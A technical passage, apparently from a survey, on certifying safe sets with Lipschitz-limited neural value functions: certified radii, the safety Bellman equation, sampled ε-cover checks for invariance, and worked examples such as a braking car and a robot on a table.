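Multiplying the network's output by 10 also multiplies its Lipschitz constant L by 10, so the certified radius |V̂(x)|/L stays the same. No L-Lipschitz function can certify more than the distance from x to its own zero level set, because its output changes by at most L times that distance between the two. A signed distance function certifies exactly that distance. Brau and colleagues note that any network with slope below 1 underestimates it.

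Raising L without rescaling V can shrink the certified radius. Suppose V is 0.5 on the safe side of a boundary and −0.5 on the other. A good fit with limit L rises at slope L through the boundary and levels off at ±0.5.

| L | largest error | distance from the boundary within which the error exceeds 0.1 | certified radius at a safe state 0.3 from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
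| 10 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A larger L confines the error to a narrower band around the jump. But the output cannot exceed 0.5 without departing from V, so dividing it by a larger L gives a smaller certified radius. With L = 1, the fit happens to equal the signed distance near the boundary and certifies the full 0.3. Matching V closely therefore conflicts with certifying large neighbourhoods.

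### Narrow safe regions

In a safe corridor of half-width w, such as the positions from which a drone can fly through a gap, every state is within w of an unsafe state. If an L-Lipschitz network has the correct sign, its output is at most zero at the unsafe states, so it is at most Lw in the corridor, and the certified radius is at most w. At L = 1, an approximation error of w can make the network label the whole corridor unsafe.

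In the system x⁺ = min{2, 1.01x} with margin 1 − x, only x = 0 is safe. The undiscounted V is 1 there, but a Lipschitz function that is correct at every other state cannot be positive at 0, so no Lipschitz certificate exists for this safe set.

Stretching the narrow axis helps when a corridor is long. If we multiply the coordinate across the corridor by 10, the corridor's half-width grows from w to 10w. In the original units, a ball around a state on the centre line can then reach w across the corridor, as before, but 10w along it. The network's Lipschitz limit must then hold in the stretched coordinates.

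In high dimensions, narrow regions also require large networks. If sample states lie on a grid with spacing 2m, a 1-Lipschitz function can take the value m or −m at each of them in any pattern. A unit cube in n dimensions holds at least (1/(2m))^n such states, or 10¹² when n = 12 and m = 0.05. A real safe set is much more regular than an arbitrary pattern, but Coiffier and Béthune warn that a smaller m requires significantly more parameters and makes training less stable.

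### Why a safety critic does not learn a distance

*CrossSafe* (2026) describes the usual safety critic as a network Q(x, u) that estimates the safety value of applying control u in state x. The critic's training is based on the safety Bellman equation, V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}, which signed distance does not in general satisfy. For example, signed distance does not satisfy it when the car brakes from 20 m/s at a distance of 50 m, with the state measured in metres and metres per second.

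| State (d, v) | margin ℓ | V | signed distance to the boundary of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 20) | 50 | 10 | 2.17 |
| (32.5, 15) | 32.5 | 10 | 2.75 |
| (20, 10) | 20 | 10 | 3.71 |
| (12.5, 5) | 12.5 | 10 | 5.55 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 8.32 |

V stays at 10, but the signed distance rises as the car slows down, because an error in speed matters less at low speed. The signed distance therefore doesn't satisfy the equation. Its value at (50, 20) would have to be at least the smaller of 50 and 2.75, but it is 2.17. A critic that fits the equation well must move away from the signed distance, even if it starts out equal to it.

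Taking minima and maxima, as the equation does, also doesn't preserve signed distance. Suppose a state is safe if x₁ > 0 or x₂ > 0, because one of two escape manoeuvres then works. Each coordinate is the exact signed distance to the boundary of the region where its manoeuvre works, and the maximum of the two has the right sign and slope 1. But at (1, 1) the maximum is 1, while the nearest unsafe state, the origin, is 1.41 away.

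One could instead train a value network on safe and unsafe labels, but these are harder to obtain than inside and outside labels for a solid object, which a geometric calculation can provide. For the car, one trajectory that stops before the wall proves that its starting state is safe, but a trajectory that hits the wall does not prove that the state is unsafe, because another control might have avoided the crash.

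### Targets steeper than the network

The limit also affects how Bellman errors build up during training. If V̂ has constant L, the discounted target that Fisac and colleagues use has a constant of up to

(1 − γ) L_ℓ + γ max{ L_ℓ, L_f L }.

Whenever this is larger than L, the next network may be unable to match its target exactly. If every fit is off by at most e and the true solution is V, the distance from V after k updates satisfies

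E_{k+1} ≤ e + γE_k,

so it eventually falls to at most about e/(1 − γ).

For x⁺ = min{2, 1.01x} with margin 1 − x, γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the target's slope can reach 1.0099. Over an interval of length 2, the error formula gives e = 0.0099 for the best fit to the target. This error can accumulate to as much as e/(1 − γ) = 0.99, while the best 1-Lipschitz fit to the true solution is off by about 0.36. Training on squared error may do worse than either, because it minimises an average and can leave large errors at states it rarely samples, such as those near a sharp boundary.

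This mismatch disappears if L is at least K, the slope bound for the true discounted value. But K grows steeply with γ, so if γ rises during training, K can exceed a fixed limit on the network. Li and colleagues' value function avoids this problem when γL_f < 1. In that case, if the network's limit is at least the larger of L_r and L_ℓ, every target computed from the network also satisfies that limit. But their value function can be extremely flat near the boundary.

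### The action input

Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy π alongside the critic and take V̂(x) = Q(x, π(x)) as the learned value. Changing the state then changes Q directly and also through the action. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) defines the constant of a critic by

|Q(x, u) − Q(y, u′)| ≤ L_Q (‖x − y‖ + ‖u − u′‖).

If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, then V̂ has a constant of at most L_Q(1 + L_π). With L_Q = 1 and L_π = 4, the bound is 5, and the certified radius is a fifth of the radius computed from L_Q alone. If L_Q is measured in the Euclidean norm of the combined state and action, the factor 1 + L_π becomes √(1 + L_π²), or about 4.1 in this example.

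If the policy switches abruptly, L_π is infinite. One remedy is to define V̂(x) as the maximum of Q(x, u) over a fixed set of controls. This maximum has Lipschitz constant L_Q for any policy. Another is to use the sampled control u₀ throughout the neighbourhood of x₀. Then Q(y, u₀) ≥ Q(x₀, u₀) − L_Q‖y − x₀‖ for every y in that neighbourhood, and this bound does not depend on L_π.

Limiting the policy's slope also has drawbacks. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) normalises the policy network to guarantee stability and reports a trade-off with performance. *HG2P* (2024) cites an earlier finding that overly strong Lipschitz constraints can stop a policy from adapting its actions to the state.

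### Experiments with Lipschitz-limited critics

Most experiments that limit a critic's slope aim to stabilise training. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) normalised a single layer of a network that plays Atari games. This raised the fairly simple Categorical-DQN to the level of the more elaborate Rainbow. They recovered most of the gain by changing only the size of the parameter updates, so the benefit came largely from optimisation rather than a smoother value function. Limiting one layer's slope also does not bound the slope of the whole network.

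*Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) applies spectral normalisation to the policy and critic to keep gradients from exploding in deeper networks, and *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to the critic to stabilise its updates. On simulated control tasks, *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) found a noticeable improvement from normalisation with one type of activation function. All of these critics estimate sums of rewards, which can tolerate a small error at each step. A safety value instead depends on the single worst moment, and its sign determines whether a state counts as safe.

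*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) has the closest experiment on safety. It studies safety filters, which override a controller's unsafe actions, for constraints that are hard to write as formulas. Training adds a penalty for steep gradients to the loss of the learned margin function ℓ. The penalty greatly reduced the largest jumps in the margin between time steps, with little loss of classification accuracy. But it only discourages steep slopes at the sampled states, and it applies to the margin, not the critic.

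None of these experiments tests a safety critic with a proven Lipschitz bound, and there appears to be no published test of one. It is therefore unknown how much of the safe set such a critic would lose in practice. The braking car would be a good first test because its exact value and safe set are known.

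## How close to the boundary can sampled checks certify?

Sampled checks cannot determine the sign of V̂ in a strip along the network's zero level set. The strip is at most about ε(1 + L/g) wide, where ε is the largest distance from a state to its nearest sample, L is the Lipschitz bound and g is the network's actual slope near the level set. This width is at most about 2ε for a gradient-norm-preserving network, where L/g is near 1, and at most about 11ε if the bound is ten times the actual slope. Proving that states beyond the strip are truly safe also requires a bound on the network's error, which is rarely available.

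### The width of the strip

An ε-cover is a finite set of samples such that every state of interest lies within ε of one of them. If V̂ has Lipschitz constant L and V̂(x_i) > Lε at a sample x_i, then V̂ is positive throughout the ball of radius ε around x_i. No weaker condition on V̂(x_i) guarantees this, because V̂ could fall at slope L all the way to the edge of the ball. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) makes the same point for classifiers, whose certified radius is the best possible given only the Lipschitz constant.

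Every state x with V̂(x) > 2Lε is certified. Its nearest sample is at most ε away, so V̂ exceeds Lε at that sample, and the sample certifies a ball that contains x. Below 2Lε, certification depends on where the samples lie.

Suppose that V̂ rises from its zero level set at slope g, so its value at distance s is gs. It then reaches the level 2Lε at distance 2Lε/g. Rescaling the output leaves L/g unchanged, so a small L does not by itself make this distance small.

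This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes V̂ can fall at slope L between x and its nearest sample. If the slope is really g, the sample's value is at least g(s − ε), and the check succeeds whenever s > ε(L/g + 1). A sample within ε of x has value at most g(s + ε), so no ball of radius ε can certify x if s < ε(L/g − 1). For ε = 0.01, these bounds give the following distances from the level set.

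| L/g | no state certified within | every state certified beyond | estimate 2εL/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

A ratio of 10 between the Lipschitz bound and the gradient norm near the zero level set can come from a loose bound on a steep network or from a tight bound on a network that is flat there. A semidefinite program may help in the first case by tightening the bound, but the second needs different layers or a different training loss. The signed distance to the same boundary has a ratio of 1, so the boundary's shape does not cause the larger ratio.

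The ratio can also vary along the boundary. The braking car's value V = d − v²/10 has slope 8.06 at 40 m/s, 4.12 at 20 m/s and 1 at a standstill. With L = 8.06 and ε = 0.1, a network that matched V exactly would have a strip about 0.2 wide at 40 m/s, 0.3 at 20 m/s and 0.9 near a standstill. Multiplying the speed by 8, as before, keeps the ratio below 1.42 everywhere, but the samples must be eight times as dense in speed for the same ε. Another option is to use a separate constant for each ball, as *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) does in its conditions on sample spacing.

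Discounting can flatten the value so much that g falls to zero at the boundary. In the reach-avoid example, with L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the 2Lε level set lies 0.68 from the boundary at γ = 0.95, 0.13 at γ = 0.98 and 0.008 at γ = 0.99.

### How much of the safe set the strip takes up

A thin strip can hold a large share of a high-dimensional set. Suppose V̂ is positive on a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so removing an outer shell of thickness 0.05 leaves 0.95^n of the volume. The shell holds about 10 per cent of a disc and 46 per cent of a 12-dimensional ball.

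With ε = 0.025, a network with L/g = 1 has a strip of up to 0.05, and one with L/g = 10 has a strip of up to 0.275.

| Dimensions | share in the strip, L/g = 1 | share in the strip, L/g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 47% |
| 6 | 26% | 85% |
| 12 | 46% | 98% |

By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a ball loses the smallest share of its volume to a strip of given width among all sets of the same volume. Limiting the loss to 10 per cent of the 12-dimensional ball requires a strip no thicker than 0.9 per cent of the radius. That means reducing ε by a factor of 5.7, which takes roughly a billion times as many samples (a later section covers sample counts).

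Grids make this worse, because the centre of a grid cell is farther from its corners in higher dimensions. On a grid with spacing 0.1, ε is 0.05√n in n dimensions, which is about 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.17 in twelve.

### Refining only where it is needed

A uniform cover wastes samples deep inside the safe set, where V̂ is large and one check could settle a much larger ball. Adaptive refinement uses the full radius of each check:

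1. Evaluate V̂ at a state x that no earlier ball covers.
2. If V̂(x) is positive, mark every state within V̂(x)/L of x as certified.
3. Sample again from the states that remain.

Graphics programs use the same idea, called sphere tracing, to find where a ray of light meets a surface. Coiffier and Béthune apply it to their 1-Lipschitz networks. The program moves along the ray by a distance equal to the network's output, evaluates the network again and repeats. If the network's slope is below 1, the result is still correct but takes more steps to reach.

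On a straight path towards the boundary, each step covers a fraction g/L of the remaining distance, so a fraction (1 − g/L)^k is left after k steps. Going from a distance of 1 to a distance of 0.01 takes one step if L/g = 1, seven if L/g = 2 and 44 if L/g = 10. Knowing the network's weights does not reduce the number of samples needed for a proof that uses only L. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) shows this for the related task of finding a function's maximum with a certified error. Its sample count is a lower bound, up to a constant factor, even for an algorithm that knows the function exactly.

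Refinement usually cannot cover every state up to the zero level set, where both V̂ and the certified radius are zero. Suppose part of the boundary is flat and the state space has two or more dimensions. Each certified ball lies on the positive side and touches the flat part in at most one point, so finitely many balls touch it in finitely many points. Every other point on the flat part is a positive distance from all the balls, so nearby positive states remain uncovered. The exceptions are regions that finitely many balls fill exactly. For example, if V̂(x) = 1 − ‖x‖, one check at the centre certifies the entire positive region.

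Certifying closer to the boundary also requires more balls. When L exceeds g, a ball that reaches to within τ of a flat boundary has a radius of at most τ/(L/g − 1). Halving τ therefore halves the largest useful radius and multiplies the number of balls needed along the boundary by about 2^{n−1}, which is 2 in the plane and 2,048 in twelve dimensions.

A program therefore needs a stopping tolerance, which is simplest to define for cells instead of balls. Let c be the centre of a cell and h the distance from c to its corners. If V̂(c) > Lh, the network is positive in the whole cell, and if V̂(c) < −Lh, it is negative there. Otherwise the program splits the cell, and it keeps splitting undecided cells until h reaches a chosen minimum. In every cell left over, |V̂(c)| ≤ Lh, so |V̂| is at most 2Lh throughout the cell. With L = 1 and a minimum h of 0.005, every undecided state has a network value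 between −0.01 and 0.01.

In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) require the leftover region to contain the entire level set and only points whose values are within the tolerance. They prefer this criterion to a small difference in volume, which could still leave critical states outside the region. They also prove that in the worst case refinement needs as many samples as a uniform grid, up to a constant factor. For example, if a function is nearly zero everywhere, the program has no cells to discard. If the function's values move away from the level quickly, the number of samples grows with the dimension of the boundary, n − 1, instead of n. This reduces the number only slightly in twelve dimensions, where half of a ball's volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 5.6 per cent of the radius.

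*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides the states into bands by the value of the function being tested and computes a separate sample spacing for each band.

The problem is milder for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a target state. They are zero only at that state, so *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) leaves a small ball around it out of the positivity check. A safety value is zero along a whole surface, and a strip around that surface takes up far more volume than a small ball.

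### Adding the network's error

Suppose we knew that |V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ e at every state. Any state with V̂(x) > e would then have V(x) > 0 and be truly safe. A sample would have to satisfy V̂(x_i) > e + Lε to certify its ball, and certification would be assured wherever

V̂(x) > e + 2Lε.

With L = g = 1, ε = 0.01 and e = 0.05, the strip is up to 0.07 wide instead of 0.02. More samples reduce only the second term.

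A single bound e is useless if V jumps. In the earlier example, where V jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, e is at least 0.5 and a good fit never rises above 0.5, so no state passes the test V̂(x) > e.

A network that never exceeds V needs no allowance for error. *ConDR* (2026) trains networks towards this property. A function never exceeds V if it satisfies a condition involving the margin and another involving the dynamics. The network's construction guarantees the margin condition, but the training loss only encourages the dynamics condition, so the trained network still needs checking.

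Measuring e directly requires the true value at the samples. If the largest gap there is m and V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then

e ≤ m + (L + L_V) ε.

This works for the car, whose V has a formula, but for most systems m is unknown and L_V may be infinite.

Another approach is to measure the residual, the gap by which V̂ fails to satisfy its own equation, because it does not involve V. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) does this over a finite horizon in continuous time. It shows that if the error in the final condition is at most ε₁ and the residual of the differential equation is at most ε₂, then V̂ is within ε₁ + ε₂T of V over a horizon of length T. A solver then either proves both bounds at every state or returns a counterexample for further training.

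In a test on the double integrator with a network of 16 neurons, the solver took 1,367 seconds to certify an error of 0.30 and, after retraining, 5,537 seconds to certify 0.243. It rejected 0.2187, and more training didn't reach that level. The function that defines the starting set never falls below −0.5, so an error of 0.243 is large. The paper acknowledges that the solver limits network size in practice.

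A discount allows a similar argument over an infinite horizon. If the discounted Bellman update changes V̂ by at most δ at every state, the contraction property gives e ≤ δ + γe, so e ≤ δ/(1 − γ). This bounds the distance to the discounted value, so it can prove safety only if the sign of that value is exact, as it is for the reach-avoid value of Li and colleagues. In their example with γ = 0.95, a residual of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.2. The value is below 0.12 at every state outside the target, so this bound certifies none of those states.

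Related theorems do not remove the difficulty. *Contract2Reach* (2026) uses a theorem that derives the quality of the resulting policy from an assumed bound on the error of each update. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) obtains errors from residuals for problems whose running cost is positive except at the goal, but a safety value has no such cost. For general high-dimensional systems, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrects the learned set with an error bound that holds only with a stated probability.

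### What a controller can do in the strip

An uncertified state may still be safe. At 40.05 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car can stop 5 cm short of it, but a sampled check with ε = 0.1 may fail there. In Brau and colleagues' terms for verifiers, the result is "unknown". A finer cover may determine the sign of V̂ at that state, but it cannot correct V̂ if the sign is wrong.

The cautious policy treats the strip as unsafe and hands over to the backup controller when V̂ falls to 2Lε instead of zero. If the network matches the car's value exactly, this threshold is 1.6 m for L = 8.06 and ε = 0.1. At 20 m/s, the backup controller then starts braking 0.08 seconds earlier. Full braking keeps V constant, so the car never enters the strip. Other systems may drift into the strip under every control, and only a condition on the next state can rule this out.

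A controller can also evaluate the network at the current state while the system is running, which takes one forward pass and needs no cover. If the measured state is within η of the true one, a value above Lη at the measured state guarantees that V̂ is positive at the true state. With η = 0.01, the car only needs a value above 0.08 m. This check narrows the strip but does not prove that the system can stay safe from the current state.

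Lindemann and colleagues allow for the strip during training. They learn a barrier function h, which proves that a set is invariant through a condition on how h changes along trajectories. They require h ≥ a at safe samples and h ≤ −b at samples from a surrounding layer that they label unsafe. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change from a to −b only over a distance of at least (a + b)/L, so they drop the requirement h ≥ a at safe samples closer than that to an unsafe sample. This permits a smoother function but shrinks the certified invariant set.

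## When does a check at sampled states prove that the next state is safe?

A proof that the next state is safe has to use the dynamics, because a positive V̂ at the current state does not determine where the system goes next. The set where V̂ ≥ 0 is invariant if V̂ is at least L_V L_cl ε at the successor of every sample in an ε-cover, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the network and L_cl is that of the closed-loop dynamics. This condition is hard to meet because the exact safety value usually has no margin at the boundary of the safe set, where even the best control can only just keep the system inside.

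### Carrying a ball of states through one step

Let F(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the next state under the policy π. Suppose f changes by at most L_fx per unit of state and L_fu per unit of control, and π has Lipschitz constant L_π. Moving from x to y changes the successor directly and also through the control, so

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(y, π(x))‖ + ‖f(y, π(x)) − f(y, π(y))‖ ≤ (L_fx + L_fu L_π) ‖x − y‖.

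The closed-loop Lipschitz constant is therefore at most L_cl = L_fx + L_fu L_π, and the constant of V̂(F(x)) is at most L_V L_cl.

Let S be the set where V̂ ≥ 0. Suppose the samples x_i form an ε-cover of S and that, at every sample,

V̂(F(x_i)) ≥ L_V L_cl ε.

Any x in S has a sample x_i within ε, so V̂(F(x)) ≥ V̂(F(x_i)) − L_V L_cl ε ≥ 0. The successor of x is therefore in S, and the same argument applies to it and to every later state, so checking one step is enough for an infinite horizon.

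The constraint has to be checked separately. If ℓ(x_i) ≥ L_ℓ ε at every sample, then ℓ is nonnegative throughout S, so every state in S is safe.

The proof does not need the sign of V̂ in the uncertain strip along the zero level set, as long as the samples cover every state that might belong to S. A sample with V̂(x_i) < −L_V ε can be dropped, since the ε-ball around it contains no state of S. S must also be bounded, because otherwise no finite cover exists. A network can easily be positive far outside its training region, but replacing V̂ with the smaller of V̂ and the signed distance to the region's edge (positive inside) keeps S within the region. The new function's Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of L_V and 1. If L_V is a local bound, it must also hold where the successor states lie.

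Errors in the controller's observation of the state increase the required margin. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) study policies that act on noisy observations, and they require their safety condition to hold for every possible noise value. If the observation is off by at most η, the control is off by at most L_π η, so the sampled check needs an extra margin of L_V L_fu L_π η.

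### A robot on a table

A small robot stands on a round table with a radius of 1.5 m. Its state x is its position relative to the centre, in metres. Each second its motors move it by u, so x⁺ = x + u, and the policy u = −x/2 halves its distance to the centre. The margin is the distance to the edge, ℓ(x) = 1.5 − ‖x‖. We use V̂(x) = 1 − ‖x‖ in place of a trained network to keep the arithmetic short.

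Here L_fx = L_fu = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so L_cl = 1.5, while L_V = L_ℓ = 1. A square grid with a spacing of 0.25 m gives ε = 0.177, and 69 grid points lie within ε of S. The outermost of these are 1.118 m from the centre. Their successors are 0.559 m from the centre, where V̂ is 0.441, which exceeds the 1.5 × 0.177 = 0.265 that the check requires. The margin at the outermost samples is 0.382, which exceeds the 0.177 that the constraint check requires. So 69 evaluations prove that a robot that starts within 1 m of the centre never falls off. A position error of up to 0.1 m adds 0.05 to the required V̂, and a draught that moves the robot by up to 0.1 m adds another 0.1. The total of 0.415 is still below 0.441.

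With a spacing of 0.5 m, ε is 0.354. The outermost samples are at the same distance as before, but the requirement rises to 0.530, so the check fails. The set is still invariant, but the bound on L_cl is too loose to show it. The bound adds the effects of the state and the control as if they acted in the same direction, whereas this control pulls the robot back. The closed-loop map is F(x) = x/2, whose Lipschitz constant is 0.5, and with that constant the requirement is only 0.177. When the model and the policy are both known, bounding F as a whole can give a tighter bound. For linear dynamics Ax + Bu and a linear policy Kx, that means using ‖A + BK‖ instead of ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ ‖K‖.

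### Why exact values leave so little room

The robot passes because its policy moves it well inside S from every boundary point. This rarely happens with an exact safety value. Without a discount, V(x) is the smaller of ℓ(x) and the value of the best successor, so at a boundary state with V(x) = 0 and ℓ(x) > 0, the best successor has value exactly 0. The check needs a margin of L_V L_cl ε, which is positive for every ε, so no cover is fine enough. The set where V ≥ c, for a higher level c, has the same problem, because if V(x) = c and ℓ(x) > c, the best successor has value exactly c. The exception is a boundary state where ℓ is zero, from which the value may rise.

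The discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues makes this worse. It sets V(x) to (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), M}, where M is the value of the best successor. With V(x) = 0 and ℓ(x) > 0, the minimum must be negative, so it equals M, and

M = −(1 − γ) ℓ(x) / γ.

From a state with value zero and a positive margin, every control takes the system out of the set. For γ = 0.99 and a margin of 20, the best next value is −0.2. More generally, if the value at x is c < ℓ(x), the best next value is c − (1 − γ)(ℓ(x) − c)/γ, which is always below c. For the braking car at γ = 0.9, the value at (35, 20) is 2.02, and the formula gives 2.02 − 0.1 × (35 − 2.02)/0.9 = −1.65, which matches the value found earlier for the next state. A network that fits this equation perfectly therefore fails the check wherever its zero level set passes through states with a positive margin.

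The reach-avoid value of Li and colleagues does leave room. Stopping now is worth min{ℓ(x), r(x)}. Continuing is worth min{ℓ(x), γM}, because every later term carries one more factor of γ than it does when counted from the successor. The better of the two gives

V_γ(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max{ r(x), γM } }.

Outside the target r(x) ≤ 0, so if V_γ(x) = c > 0, the maximum must come from γM, and

M ≥ c/γ.

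With disturbances, M is the worst case over them under the best control.

| Value function | State on the edge of the set | Best next value | Room above the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted safety | V = 0, ℓ > 0 | 0 | none |
| Discounted safety | V = 0, ℓ > 0 | −(1 − γ)ℓ/γ | negative |
| Discounted reach-avoid | V = c > 0, outside the target | at least c/γ | at least c(1 − γ)/γ |

At c = 0 the reach-avoid value has no guaranteed room either, so the certificate must use a positive level. If the samples cover the part of the set V̂ ≥ c outside the target, and each successor has V̂ ≥ c + L_V L_cl ε, the system stays in the set until it arrives. For the exact value this works when

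ε ≤ c(1 − γ) / (γ L_V L_cl).

Staying in the set does not prove that the system reaches the target, since with a learned V̂ it might circle forever. To prove that it does, one can require V̂(F(x_i)) ≥ V̂(x_i) + L_V(L_cl + 1)ε + δ for some positive δ. Then V̂ rises by at least δ at every step outside the target, which can happen only finitely many times because V̂ is bounded on a bounded set.

The margin is small in practice. In the one-dimensional example with boundary 0.5, setting the level c to the value at x = 0.4 requires ε ≤ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at γ = 0.99, 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ at γ = 0.98 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ at γ = 0.95. If V̂ is only within e of the exact value, the guaranteed margin falls to c(1 − γ)/γ − e(1 + γ)/γ. In this example, an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at γ = 0.99 leaves almost no margin.

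### The sample spacing and the length of a step

One limit applies to every V̂, however it was trained. In one step V̂ can rise by at most L_V times the distance the system moves. At a sample on the zero level set it starts from zero, so the check can pass only if

‖F(x_i) − x_i‖ ≥ L_cl ε.

The robot moves 0.5 m in one step from the edge of its set, so ε can be at most 0.33 there. Rescaling the network does not change this limit. Shorter time steps lower it, because the distance moved shrinks in proportion to the time step while L_cl typically approaches 1. Simulating a system at 100 steps per second instead of 10 therefore requires a cover about ten times as fine. Following the system for several steps before checking partly avoids the need for a finer cover.

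This limit makes the check all but impossible to pass for the braking car. A car that never hits the wall must stop or slow down towards a stop, so any closed invariant set that respects the constraint contains some stopped states, but not all of them, since some are beyond the wall. Therefore V̂ = 0 at some stopped state, and the successor of that state is the state itself. The successor of the nearest sample then has V̂ at most L_V L_cl ε. The check could pass only if V̂ rose at the full permitted rate between the two successors, which leaves no slack in the bounds.

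One way around this is to pose a reach-avoid problem whose target is a near-standstill. A car moving slower than 1 m/s and more than 0.5 m from the wall can stop in time, so it can count as having reached the target. The one-step check then has to cover only faster cars.

### What a decay condition changes

A barrier function usually has to satisfy a slightly different condition,

V̂(F(x)) ≥ (1 − λ) V̂(x), with λ between 0 and 1.

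Zhi and colleagues use this condition with the opposite sign. At λ = 1 it is the invariance condition V̂(F(x)) ≥ 0. At λ = 0, V̂ may never decrease along a trajectory, so every set of the form V̂ ≥ c is invariant. For λ between 0 and 1, V̂ may decrease by at most a fraction λ of its current value at each step.

The sampled version tests the difference q(x) = V̂(F(x)) − (1 − λ)V̂(x). Its Lipschitz constant is at most L_V(L_cl + 1 − λ), so the check is

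q(x_i) ≥ L_V (L_cl + 1 − λ) ε.

The extra term arises because the check compares two values of V̂ instead of one. For the robot with λ = 0.5, q is 0.5 at every state, and with a spacing of 0.25 m the requirement is 0.354, so the check passes. With λ = 0, the check must fail at the centre, because V̂ has its maximum there and cannot rise further, so q is zero while the requirement is 0.442. On a bounded set, the check can therefore hold everywhere with a margin only if some decay is permitted.

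The decay condition creates no margin at the boundary, because the term with λ vanishes where V̂(x) = 0 and the successor must still have a positive value. If the condition also holds outside S, it helps a system that has been pushed out of S to recover. With λ = 0.1, a value of −1 rises to at least −0.48 after seven steps. Zhi and colleagues' definition imposes the condition on the whole state space, which is more than the safety proof needs and sometimes impossible. For example, a car at rest beyond the wall has a negative value that never increases, so it violates the condition for every positive λ.

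The larger benefit of a barrier function is that it does not have to satisfy the Bellman equation, so training can aim for a smaller set, provided the controller moves the state inwards from its boundary at a good rate. For the car, the function h = d − v²/8 is based on a braking strength of 4 m/s², although 5 is available. At speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, full braking raises h by 0.625, 1.875, 3.125 and 4.375 in one step, whereas V = d − v²/10 does not change. However, h excludes a car at 45 m and 20 m/s, which could stop 5 m short of the wall. Like V, h does not increase when the car is stopped, so the check still has to treat standstill separately.

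### Policies that jump

A policy that jumps has no finite L_cl, and both value-maximising policies and safety filters can jump. The remedy described earlier for critics also works here. If the sampled control u_i stays fixed throughout the ball around x_i, then for every x within ε of x_i

V̂(f(x, u_i)) ≥ V̂(f(x_i, u_i)) − L_V L_fx ε.

If V̂(f(x_i, u_i)) ≥ L_V L_fx ε at every sample, each state in S has at least one control that keeps the system in S. The threshold no longer includes the policy's Lipschitz constant. On the 0.5 m grid, the robot failed when the threshold was 0.530, but it passes this check, which has a threshold of 0.354.

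The check at sampled states certifies the policy "use the control u_i stored at a sample within ε of the present state". The deployed policy may differ from u_i by up to L_π ε inside the ball, or by any amount if it is discontinuous. The guarantee also holds for two other kinds of policy. The first is a controller that maximises V̂(f(x, u)) over all available controls. Its next state has a V̂ at least as high as the one u_i would reach, so that state is also in S, even if the controller is discontinuous. A controller that maximises a separately trained critic Q(x, u) doesn't have this guarantee, because Q may rank the controls differently. The second is a filter that accepts a proposed control only when V̂(f(x, u)) ≥ 0 at the actual state and otherwise applies a certified backup control. Engineers then have to certify only the backup. A filter that checks only V̂ at the present state can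 intervene too late, because one step can lower V̂ by as much as L_V times the distance moved.

Holding the control fixed works only if the dynamics are continuous in the state for that control. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example in which states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1. The system moves to 1 if the state is below the action, moves to 0 if it is above, and stays put if the two are equal. The task is to reach 1. Action 1 achieves this from every state, so the value is constant and its Lipschitz constant is zero, even though the transition function is discontinuous. A smooth value is therefore not evidence that a sampled check can work. If the sample at 0.5 stores action 0.5, states on either side of it move to opposite ends, whereas with action 1 every state in the ball moves to 1 and L_fx is zero.

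### From Lyapunov networks to barrier functions

Control engineers first used this kind of check on neural networks to prove stability. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, trained a Lyapunov function v, which should fall along every trajectory towards zero at an equilibrium. If v falls at every state of a set v ≤ c other than the equilibrium, that set is invariant and the system converges to the equilibrium. They took the sampled condition from earlier work with fixed Lyapunov functions. With Δv(x) = v(F(x)) − v(x), it is

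Δv(x_i) < −L_Δv τ

at points that cover the set to within τ, where L_Δv is the Lipschitz constant of Δv. They assume a given policy and a Lipschitz closed loop, and need only inputs and outputs of the dynamics, not a formula.

They tested it on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, which falls over past a certain angle. The network had three layers of 64 neurons and was positive by construction. Training started from a small certified set and repeated three steps:

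1. Sample states from a slightly larger set and simulate them forward.
2. Label a state safe if its trajectory enters the certified set, and update the network to separate safe from unsafe states.
3. Find the largest set v ≤ c that passes the check.

After 18 updates, the certified set covered most of the true region, more than the sets obtained with a quadratic function or a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial method could not account for the torque limit. Progress was uneven because an update could break the decrease condition somewhere and shrink the certified set.

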